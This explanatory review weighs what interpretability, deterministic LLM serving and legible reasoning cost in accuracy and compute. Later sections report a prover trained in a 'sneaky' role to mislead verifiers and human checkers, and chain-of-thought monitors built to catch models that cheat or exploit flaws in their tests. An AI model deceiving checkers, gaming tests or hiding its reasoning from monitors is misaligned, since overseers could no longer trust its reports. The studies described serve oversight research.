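How much accuracy a developer gives up can depend on which interpretable model they choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine interpretable methods for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, with four methods in both groups. It used 216 real tables of data and allowed up to 50 rounds of tuning for each setting. For quantities, the EBM ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear regression was near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight advantage, but the other methods overlapped too much for a stable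 ranking. The study tested no opaque models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy interpretable models give up. But its results imply that a study that predicts quantities can overstate that loss if linear regression is its only interpretable model.

Interpretability also required more computing time. Searching for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the standard rule-of-thumb method, and produced smaller trees with slightly lower accuracy. Billa and colleagues call the extra time an "interpretability tax". But every final training run was limited to five minutes on a single processor core, so for tables of this size the extra time is small compared with the months of staff time that Crook and colleagues worry about.

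### Whether people understand the interpretable models

Even a small loss of accuracy needs a justification, usually that people will understand the model. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured both accuracy and understanding. They used data on Portuguese students to predict who was at risk of failing, and data on house prices in King County, Washington, to help tax assessors decide which homes to inspect. For each problem, they trained two interpretable models and two opaque ones.

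Participants saw the profile of a student or house and predicted the model's output. In another task, they also saw the output and picked the feature that had contributed most to it. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in understanding between the interpretable and opaque models. People working with opaque models had the best average results on both tasks, for both students and houses.

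This is partly because people misread the supposedly readable models. When shown a decision tree, they often chose the top question as the most important, whether or not it was, despite detailed instructions. Extra information about a model also confused some of them.

The interpretable and opaque models were about equally accurate on general measures. The opaque models did better only on measures tied to how people would use the predictions, such as how many of the top-ranked 25% of cases were correct. That difference could matter a great deal to a school with 400 students and 100 tutoring places, because it needs the right students in the top quarter of its list and won't gain much from a model that ranks the other 300 equally well.

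An earlier experiment with 1,000 participants gave a more favourable result for interpretable models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked people to work out a model's output from a given input, and then how it would change if the input changed slightly. People made more mistakes when this took more arithmetic operations. The results fit the common view that decision trees and logistic regression are easier to follow than neural networks.

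The experiments' results may differ because people had different tasks. Slack and colleagues tested whether people could carry out a model's calculation. Bell and colleagues asked them to predict its answer, which they could sometimes do without following the calculation, because any sensible model is likely to flag a student who has failed before. Such guesses fail when a model does something no sensible person would expect, like the pneumonia network that rated asthmatics as low-risk, and those cases matter most to an auditor. Neither experiment tested whether people could find such a fault. Bell and colleagues' result is good evidence that an interpretable model doesn't automatically help its everyday users, but weaker evidence about whether it helps an auditor who has a week to study it.

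### When a less accurate model leads to better decisions

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) accepts that a developer may have to choose between the most accurate model and an interpretable one. The constraint argument allows for this. Fazelpour objects to the further step of concluding that an organisation must then choose between accurate decisions and understandable ones. The medical argument from aspirin and lithium relies on this step when it moves from the accuracy of a diagnostic model to the number of patients doctors diagnose correctly.

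A model's predictions may not lead to good decisions, for several reasons. The model may predict the wrong thing. A school wants to know which students would benefit from tutoring, but its records show only who failed, and a student who failed because of a long illness may need something else. The model is also only one part of a process that includes teachers, parents and a timetable. And conditions change once people start to use the model. For example, teachers who learn that absences count towards a tutoring place may record them differently.

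A less accurate model could lead to better decisions. Suppose the opaque model's list of 100 students includes 62 who would fail without help, and the interpretable model's list includes 58. Teachers have no basis for changing the opaque list, but they can see that ten students are on the interpretable list only because they were absent for sports competitions. They replace those ten, none of whom would have failed, with ten others, six of whom would have. The final list includes 64 students who would fail without help, two more than the opaque model's list.

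The teachers could also make the list worse. If six of the ten students they removed would have failed, and only three of the replacements would have, the list would include just 55 students who would have failed. So Fazelpour is right that a less accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to less accurate decisions, but the result depends on how well people use what they can see in the model. Bell and colleagues give some reason to doubt that people use it well. Fazelpour also acknowledges that looking at the whole process often reveals new conflicts between values.

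Interpretability also does not guarantee that a model will cope when the data change. Billa and colleagues ran a second set of tests in which the outcomes in the test data differed systematically from those in training. When the task was to predict a quantity, the EBM still ranked near the top, but ordinary decision trees, which are among the easiest models to follow, ranked lower than before.

### Why results on tables say little about text

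A GAM works on a table because each column is meaningful by itself. In a photograph, each column would be the brightness of one pixel, and no curve for that pixel would help much in recognising a chair that could be anywhere in the picture.

Text has the same problem. A GAM with one column for each word in the heating-pad booklet would make much the same mistake on "this pad cannot burn you" as the keyword program did, because "burn" would add the same number of points in any sentence. A pair term for "cannot" and "burn" would help with that sentence, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion possible pairs, and the meaning of many warnings depends on longer combinations of words and word order.

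The benchmarks don't cover this kind of task. Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets derived from images and other sources that were not originally tables. INSEAD Knowledge's article, which encourages companies to try simple models first, concedes that an opaque model may be the only feasible option for tools such as ChatGPT. Rudin makes a similar concession about images and language. A general-purpose model also has to write open-ended answers, while a GAM returns a single number. The evidence from tables is therefore a good guide for a bank choosing a credit scorecard, but the bank can learn almost nothing from it about how much accuracy an interpretable chatbot would give up.

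A developer could combine the two by having a language model fill in a table, with a row for each hazard and a column for whether the booklet warns about it. A short, readable rule would then turn the table into a verdict. An auditor could follow the rule completely, but the hardest judgments would still happen inside the language model.

### A language model with most of its connections removed

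In an ordinary transformer, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by limiting the number of connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and a weight of zero means no connection. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. They allowed all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

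The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues measured how readable they were in three steps.

1. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. One is to decide whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, freezing everything else at its average value. The part had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
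3. They counted the nonzero weights in that part, which they call a circuit, and averaged the counts over the 20 tasks.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another identifies which kind of mark opened it, and a later component copies that information to the point where the quotation closes.

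Reading a circuit also helped the researchers find a fault. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model in effect averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that a long enough list would make the model get the closing brackets wrong, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This supports the claim that people find more faults in a system they can inspect, although the behaviour here was very simple.

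How much capability a model loses depends on what the developer holds fixed. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to read but worse at predicting code. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both readability and prediction, so a developer can recover some of the lost capability by using a bigger network.

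Gao and colleagues describe their models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with ten million nonzero weights has ten billion weights in total. The training method calculates updates for all ten billion at every step and then discards nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama 4 Maverick, the model that Anthropic used to test FlashProve, has about 400 billion weights, roughly ten thousand times that number.

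Interpreting circuits also takes labour. Gao and colleagues fully interpreted circuits for three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each. If a useful model had 10,000 such behaviours, one person working at that rate would need about forty years to interpret them.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights instead of whole circuits. The tests covered one of OpenAI's sparse models for code, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with about 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, far more than in the ordinary ones. But one weight can have different roles in many circuits, so explaining weights individually isn't yet enough to explain what the model will do.

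Gao and colleagues have also begun training sparse models to serve as readable stand-ins for existing ordinary models, with "bridges" that translate between the internal states of the two. The results are preliminary. If the method works at scale, a company could keep its most capable model and give auditors the stand-in to read. Because the stand-in would be a post hoc explanation, auditors would have to check how closely it matched the original before relying on it.

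## What deterministic output costs and what it shows

Making a language model repeat itself exactly involves a much smaller tradeoff than making it readable, because engineers change only how a server runs the model, not the model itself. Exact repetition slows the model down, though the slowdown has shrunk for open-weight models since 2025. The limit on which models a developer can use may be a bigger drawback. In a test of fourteen commercial deployments in October 2026, none repeated all its answers exactly, so a developer who insists on exact repetition may have to give up the most capable models.

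### Chosen randomness and accidental variation

To write each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the server favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, the same prompt often produces different answers, though in principle it should produce the same one every time.

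*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two sources of variation. Sampling is a design choice that an operator can turn off, while the variation that remains at temperature zero is an accident of how computers do arithmetic. The paper also distinguishes bitwise determinism from distributional reproducibility, where only the frequencies of different answers hold steady. A document checker that returns "met" on 70% of runs in March and 70% in June is distributionally reproducible but not bitwise deterministic.

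Verifying distributional reproducibility takes many more runs than verifying bitwise reproducibility. If a sampled system's rate of "met" answers falls from 70% to 60%, an auditor needs about 350 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With a bitwise-deterministic system, the auditor can detect a changed answer with a single rerun.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Graphics processors (GPUs) are efficient only when they handle many requests together, so a server groups the requests that have arrived into a batch. The batch size keeps changing, and this can change a user's answer through a chain of four steps.

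1. The batch size changes the order of additions. Much of a model's work consists of adding up lists of numbers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, give the example of a list of four: a, b, c and d. A GPU with only one such list splits it between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four lists, it gives each processor whole lists and computes ((a + b) + c) + d.
2. Rounding makes the order matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the numbers are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding them one at a time gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 at every step. Adding them in pairs gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.
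3. A rounding difference can change which token is likeliest. Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are tiny and usually harmless. But in an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A very small error is enough to swap them.
4. One changed token alters everything after it, because the model reads its own earlier tokens before writing the next.

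In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again in changing batches, and compared the 512-token answers. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

The GPU would give the same answer to the same request if the batch size stayed the same, but batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which no user can see or control. An operator could fix the batch size by running every request alone, but would then serve far fewer people.

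### The price of a fixed order

In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published a remedy that rewrites several kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call such kernels batch-invariant. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving open-weight models, adopted the approach.

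A fixed order is slower because the GPU can no longer use whichever order suits the batch. Gond and colleagues found that Thinking Machines' kernel for multiplying matrices reached at most 194 trillion operations a second, against 527 trillion for the standard one. Other parts of the work slow down less. Across eight workloads, SGLang's deterministic mode lost between 24% and 36% of its throughput, the number of tokens it processes per second. (Lost throughput is not the same as extra running time. A server that loses 36% of its throughput takes 56% longer to finish the same job.)

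Batch-invariant kernels also slow down everyone in the batch, even if only one person needs a repeatable answer. LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues described in January 2026, avoids this. It generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, then replays them in a pass of fixed size, where the order of additions is always the same. It keeps the tokens that match, discards everything after the first mismatch and continues from there. Replaying is fast because the model can process existing tokens in parallel. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the overhead further by replaying only where the choice between tokens was close.

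CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues described in August 2026, instead pads every batch to one size with dummy requests and processes each new prompt by itself. This works because most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch's total size stays fixed. The table compares both systems with ordinary serving and with batch-invariant kernels.

| Test | Ordinary serving | Batch-invariant kernels | Newer method |
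|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven requests, one of which must repeat exactly | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second | LLM-42: 911 tokens per second |
| One new token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | CoRun: 32.6 ms |

In the second test, exact repetition made a step take 4.6 times as long with batch-invariant kernels and only 1.7 times as long with CoRun. The difference between the two rows doesn't show that the overhead is falling, because the researchers used different models and workloads. They also disagree about LLM-42. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads when every request had to repeat, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. Larger models may explain some of the difference. LLM-42 discarded 18% of its tokens on a model with 8 billion parameters and 24% on one with 32 billion. It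 discarded 45% on a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, perhaps because a rounding error can send a token to a different part.

When only one request is active, CoRun can be slower than the kernels it was meant to improve on, because most of the batch is padding. It suits a company that processes thousands of documents overnight better than a clinic that sends one at a time.

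With either method, an auditor can reliably reproduce an answer only if the company used the repeatable process to generate it, so the company can't serve requests quickly and add determinism later for an audit. With LLM-42, the company marks which requests need repeatable answers before answering them. An auditor who can rerun only the marked requests should ask who chose them.

A "deterministic mode" can also fall short of full determinism. *Vosti* (2026) defines a deterministic system as one that computes identical scores for every possible token whenever the model, configuration, prompt and state of the random-number generator are the same. The modes in vLLM and SGLang both failed this standard because their scores changed with conditions such as how the server divided up long prompts and whether it reused earlier computations.

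### Fourteen deployments and seventy prompts

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) measured the output customers get from commercial models on a task similar to the heating-pad example. Each prompt contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement, such as testing at least two meters with at least ten measurements per glucose level. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence.

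Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud platform. Each of the fourteen deployments received 70 prompts, five times a day on two consecutive days. The table shows selected results from the first day, along with those for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that Suzuki ran on a single GPU with batch-invariant kernels.

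| Deployment | Prompts where the label changed | Prompts where the cited passages changed | Prompts where anything changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, self-hosted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
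| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

Ten of the fourteen deployments changed at least one label between runs on the same day. Two more, both serving Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave stable labels on each day but changed one or two between days, so a one-day test would have missed the change. For one prompt, five runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day produced one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine". The evidence was less stable than the labels, which matters because an expert would check the evidence.

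These results don't show how much of the variation is accidental. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accept the setting but ignore it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero, so ordinary sampling may account for much of the variation in the others. With reasoning turned down, seven of the eight deployments that allowed it became less stable. The number of prompts on which GPT-6 Luna's label changed rose from 14 to 42 through OpenAI's own service. A zero in the table doesn't prove stability either, because a model that departed from its usual answer on 45% of runs would still give that answer five times in a row about 5% of the time.

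Suzuki's cleanest comparison used only Gemma. Eight senders submitted the 70 prompts at once, first with batch invariance on and then with it off. With it on, all 350 outputs were identical to those from sending the prompts one by one. With it off, the output varied on 58 prompts and the label on 5. Only this setting changed, so the differences came from how the server grouped requests. The run took 18% longer with batch invariance on.

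### Repeating a whole pipeline

For a system's output to be repeatable, the steps around the model must be repeatable too. Suzuki's full system reads the documents, using optical character recognition for scanned pages, and splits the text into short passages. It retrieves the six that best match the requirement, passes them to Gemma and checks the quotations in the answer. On 337 documents and 776 assessments, every stage produced identical output when processing was interrupted, done in a different order, repeated on another day or moved to another machine with the same type of GPU.

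Each stage needed its own fix. Without batch invariance, the text that character recognition extracted changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents. A standard search index returned different passages for 3 of 33 queries after Suzuki rebuilt it from the same data. When eight assessments ran at once, a change to how the server divided up prompts altered more than a hundred outputs. *Vosti* had found the same weakness.

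Changing the type of GPU also stopped the outputs from matching. Even when Gemma received exactly the same prompt, 30 of 650 labels changed. This limits how long results can be reproduced exactly, because manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least ten years, and the same GPU may be hard to find by then. It also suggests that roughly one label in twenty was so close to a tie that rounding decided it. Tests on a single type of GPU would not distinguish those labels from the rest, because the system repeats them all exactly.

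### The accuracy that nobody measured

Suzuki did not measure how often any of the models was right, so the capability lost by giving up frontier models on this task is unknown. Gemma has a perfect row in the table but could still be wrong more often than every commercial model. If Gemma mislabelled 10% of items and Claude Opus 5.5 mislabelled 4%, switching to Gemma for repeatability would give a manufacturer six more wrong labels in every hundred. If the two were equally accurate, the only drawback would be the extra running time.

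The favourable half of the results also warrants caution. Suzuki works for the company that sells the pipeline and has applied for a patent on it, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the findings.

Any such loss would come from the choice of model, not from determinism, because batch-invariant kernels change the rounding but not the model's parameters. Large models can also run deterministically. Zhao and colleagues ran CoRun on DeepSeek-V3 and on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. A frontier company could probably offer a repeatable mode at a higher price, and customers could then get exact repetition by paying more instead of using a less capable model.

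### The case for letting answers vary

Joshi and colleagues think exact repetition is the wrong goal for most uses, even if it requires no extra resources. A language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and they argue that showing only one hides both what the model can do and what could go wrong. They accept, however, that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

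To support their argument about reasoning, they compare one greedy answer with 16 sampled answers on two sets of arithmetic problems and one set of yes-or-no questions. They count a problem as solved by sampling if any of the 16 answers is right.

| Model | One greedy answer | At least one of 16 samples right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 73% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 64% | 72% |

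Joshi and colleagues describe these values as simulated, so the table illustrates their argument but isn't evidence for it. The scoring is also generous, because someone who answered each yes-or-no question by tossing a coin 16 times would almost always be right at least once. Extra samples are useful only if there is a way to identify the correct one.

A majority vote is a fairer test, and its arithmetic is sound. If each sample is right 60% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of nine samples is right 73% of the time. On tests of recognising sentiment and sarcasm, most models reportedly gained between 8 and 22 percentage points from a vote over 16 samples, although one of the accompanying graphs is marked as a placeholder. Voting also multiplies the computation by the number of samples, far more than Suzuki's 18% overhead for determinism.

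The argument about safety starts from a formula. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability q, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each sampled answer has a q = 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k = 16 samples is about 15%. The greedy answer to the same prompt may be harmless, and a tester who looks only at that answer then records no risk. In simulations, DeepSeek-R1-Distill gave harmful greedy answers to 3% of the attack prompts, but at least one of eight samples was harmful for 28%. The figures were 6% and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 60% and 75% for Phi-2, a weaker model. Greedy testing therefore missed the largest share of the risk in the models that looked safest under it. These simulated attack success rates are weak evidence of how large the gap between greedy and sampled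 results is in real models.

The formula alone shows that auditors should test a system the way people will use it. If a chatbot samples its answers and users can regenerate them, a single greedy answer per prompt is a poor test, and even fifty samples can miss a rare danger. A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in fifty runs, but would appear about a hundred times in a million uses.

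The conclusion is different for a system that is itself greedy and bitwise-deterministic. Such a system gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so a user who resends the prompt never sees the harmful samples. Other wordings of the prompt can still produce harmful answers, and the auditor has to search for them. An attacker who finds a wording that works can rely on it every time, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

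### Varied answers that an auditor can repeat

Distinguishing variety from repeatability resolves much of this disagreement. The experiments on reasoning and safety compare greedy decoding with sampling, not ordinary kernels with batch-invariant ones. They are therefore evidence against always choosing the most likely token, but not against being able to reproduce what the server did.

A server can give varied answers and still reproduce each one by sampling with a seed. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. An operator who wants 16 different answers can use seeds 1 to 16 and log them, and an auditor can later regenerate the ninth answer with seed 9. In SGLang's version, which Gond and colleagues also use, the server computes a small random bonus for each candidate token from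 the seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total.

Repeatable sampling requires a fixed order of additions as well as a fixed seed. Suppose the model gives "met" a probability of 0.7000, and the server returns "met" if its random number is below that. If the random number is 0.69995, the answer is "met". If a different batch size changes the order of additions and lowers the probability to 0.6999, the same seed gives "not met".

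Zhao and colleagues tested the combination on three large models. They ran 32 prompts through each model, alone and in a batch of 32, at a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed. Every chosen token and its probability matched. The answers were at most eight tokens long, so this is a weak test of a system meant for long reasoning. But nothing in the method depends on length, and in principle a company can keep the benefits of sampling and still let an auditor repeat each answer, which is the reply to Joshi and colleagues.

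Deterministic output creates a new way to cheat. A manufacturer whose documents have only a 20% chance of a "met" verdict could try twenty seeds, with a 99% chance that at least one returns "met", and log only a run that did. An auditor who repeated that run would get the same verdict. Fixing the seed before anyone sees an answer would prevent this, for instance through a public draw like the one in the hypothetical college's lottery.

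### Fixed code around a varying model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and surround it with ordinary code that enforces certain rules. In Suzuki's pipeline, after Gemma answers, a program searches the cited passage for each quotation and removes any it cannot find. If no quotation is left, the program changes the label to "Cannot determine". In the main run of 776 assessments, the program removed 41 quotations and changed 32 labels.

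The code guarantees that every quotation in the final record appears in its source, whatever the model wrote. This would hold even for a frontier model whose answers vary, so it is the kind of invariant that Kroll and colleagues recommend. An auditor can confirm it by reading the program. But the final label is repeatable only if the model's answers are, because the code gives different results for different answers.

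| What fixed code can ensure | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|
| Every quotation exists in the cited passage | Whether it is relevant, and whether a better passage contradicts it |
| No "Satisfied" label without a quotation | Whether the quotation supports the label |
| The label is one of the permitted three | Whether the label is right |

In the prompt that split Claude Opus 5.5's answers, the "Satisfied" run quoted a study that used ten meters. The "Not satisfied" run quoted a different study from the same document, one that tested five meters with two replicates each. If both runs copied the text accurately, the check would pass both, and someone reading only the code would not learn that the answer depended on which study the model looked at.

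Such rules can also discard good answers. Some of the 32 labels that Suzuki's program changed may have been right even though the quotation differed from the source by a word. The rule is cautious because it can only change a verdict to "Cannot determine", but it creates more work for the experts who receive those cases.

Fixed code can also use variation. A developer could run each case with five seeds chosen in advance and refer it to an expert whenever the labels disagree. On Suzuki's prompts, five runs of Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's service disagreed on the label in 11 of 70 cases, so this rule would send about 16% of cases to an expert. It would not catch a mistake the model makes all five times.

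## The price of readable reasoning in language models

An auditor may be unable to tell whether a language model's answer is right by rerunning it, but the model can show its reasoning, and developers can train it to do so more clearly. This has lowered accuracy in some experiments and required more computing power in others. Developers may be able to avoid most of the accuracy loss by having a second model rewrite the first one's solutions. The extra computing is harder to avoid, because some of the methods that improve capability with the least computing also let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

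### Training a model to convince a checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on grade-school math problems. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward steps that a reader can follow. A model trained this way became accurate, but its solutions looked very different from human ones, and people with limited time found them hard to judge.

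Their remedy is a game between two models from the GPT-4 family. A prover writes solutions, and a smaller verifier, which doesn't see the right answer, scores each one from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. The researchers randomly assign the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it should convince the verifier, using correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky.

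Any solution that fits the role must get a higher reward than any solution that doesn't, and among those that fit, a higher verifier score must bring a higher reward. One simple way to do this is to give a reward of 1 + v, where v is the verifier's score, to a solution that fits the role and zero to one that doesn't.

| Role | Solution | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | 0.9 | 1.9 |
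| Helpful | Right | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Helpful | Wrong | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Sneaky | Right | 0.9 | 0 |

In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the new verifier. As the sneaky solutions get subtler, the verifier becomes harder to fool, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the stricter verifier will still accept.

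Kirchner and colleagues borrow two terms from the theory of proofs to describe a perfect outcome. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it. In symbols, for every problem x, with h(x) for the helpful prover's solution and z for a solution from any such prover,

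completeness: h(x) is right and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: if z is wrong, v(x, z) = 0.

They prove that a stable outcome of the game has both properties if the prover can be any function and the verifier commits to its strategy first. Real models are more limited, so in practice they looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that a limited set of attacks rarely fools.

The verifier was a stand-in for people, so the more important test was on humans. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that helpful solutions written for a small model also became easier for humans to judge. The method therefore helps people review helpful solutions, but it also makes the model better at misleading them when it is assigned the sneaky role.

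### The legibility tax

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The helpful prover improved in later rounds, so longer training recovers some of the loss.

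Reviewers would have to catch far more mistakes to make up for a 20-point loss in accuracy. The legible model gets 40 answers in every hundred wrong, twice as many as the more accurate model. If reviewers catch 30% of the more accurate model's mistakes, they would have to catch 65% of the legible model's to leave the same number uncorrected. That means correcting 26 answers in every hundred instead of 6.

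Kim and Lee, of KAIST, think much of the tax arises because the prover in the original game has to both find the right answer and present it in a form that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness combines these demands, since it requires every answer to be right. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the answers that are right, so a model can meet their condition and still get some problems wrong.

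They then divide the work between two models.

1. A solver trains only to get the right answer, however awkward its solution looks.
2. The researchers freeze the solver, and a translator rewrites its solutions. The translator has to keep the solver's answer and write something that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. It receives the right answer in advance, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.
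4. The verifier learns to distinguish right from wrong solutions by both translators.

Kim and Lee tested each version on 1,024 problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover doing both jobs | 22.3% |

Using the translator reduced the number of correct answers by about one across the whole test. This suggests that the joint method's loss of accuracy comes from the method itself, not from making the reasoning legible.

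The evidence is thin, though. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The solver failed on 43% of grade-school problems, so the results reveal little about how translation would work on a frontier model's reasoning, which may be far harder to restate simply. The joint method did much worse here than in the original study. It lost 61% of the solver's accuracy, while Kirchner and colleagues' prover lost a quarter of its baseline's. Kim and Lee suggest that this was partly because their joint prover could not reason at length before writing its proof. A fairer test of the joint method might have shown a smaller loss.

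They also didn't test the translations with human readers. The translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, which is encouraging, but the 56.9% measures only how often the answers survived translation. Nobody yet knows whether people catch more mistakes in the translations than in the originals.

The method also has difficulty when the solver is wrong, because a faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer. In Kim and Lee's theoretical game, both translators are then trying to get a wrong answer past the verifier, so how well the method protects a reader depends entirely on how sound the verifier is.

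Even a perfect translation may not show how the solver reached its answer. The solver might output 60 only because the problem resembles one from its training, and the translator could then write a correct derivation of 60 that the solver never made. This is harmless if the reader only wants to know whether 60 is right, but it could mislead an auditor who wants to know what determined the answer. Kirchner and colleagues aim only to help readers check whether an answer is right, and their method does not take into account how the model reasoned.

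### Paying with computing power

To find out why a model did something, a monitor needs the reasoning the model used at the time. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. The paper introduces 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 test environments.

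- In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to work out from the chain of thought whether the hint influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to identify the route the model took.
- Outcome tests use a property that the researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its own tests. The monitor has to predict this property.

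The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

In almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor, so developers can make a model more monitorable by having it reason for longer. The researchers trained a family of models whose training compute before reinforcement learning spanned two orders of magnitude. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that did equally well on tests of science, mathematics and programming. A small model that reasoned for a long time could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it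 was easier to monitor.

The drawback is that the small model uses more computing power in total. OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax. Its size depends on the models, but a hypothetical case shows how it arises. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a company could choose between these options:

| Option | Parameters | Tokens of reasoning | Relative computation |
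|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 100 billion | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 20 billion | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| Large model, somewhat longer reasoning | 100 billion | 3,000 | 1.5 |

If the first two options are equally capable, the company uses 50% more computation to get reasoning that is easier to monitor. But it could have used the same amount of computation on the third option and got a slightly more capable system. OpenAI also calls that small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". Users' waiting time could matter too, but the researchers did not measure it.

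These results are somewhat uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one departed noticeably from the trend. They measured capability on the kinds of problem the models had trained on, so a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar kinds.

A company can also limit the extra work to answers it has a reason to check. After a model has answered, the monitor can ask a follow-up question, such as whether the model made meaningful use of a hint, and read the reasoning that the question prompts. This generally improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning, evidently because the replies revealed less than the reasoning did.

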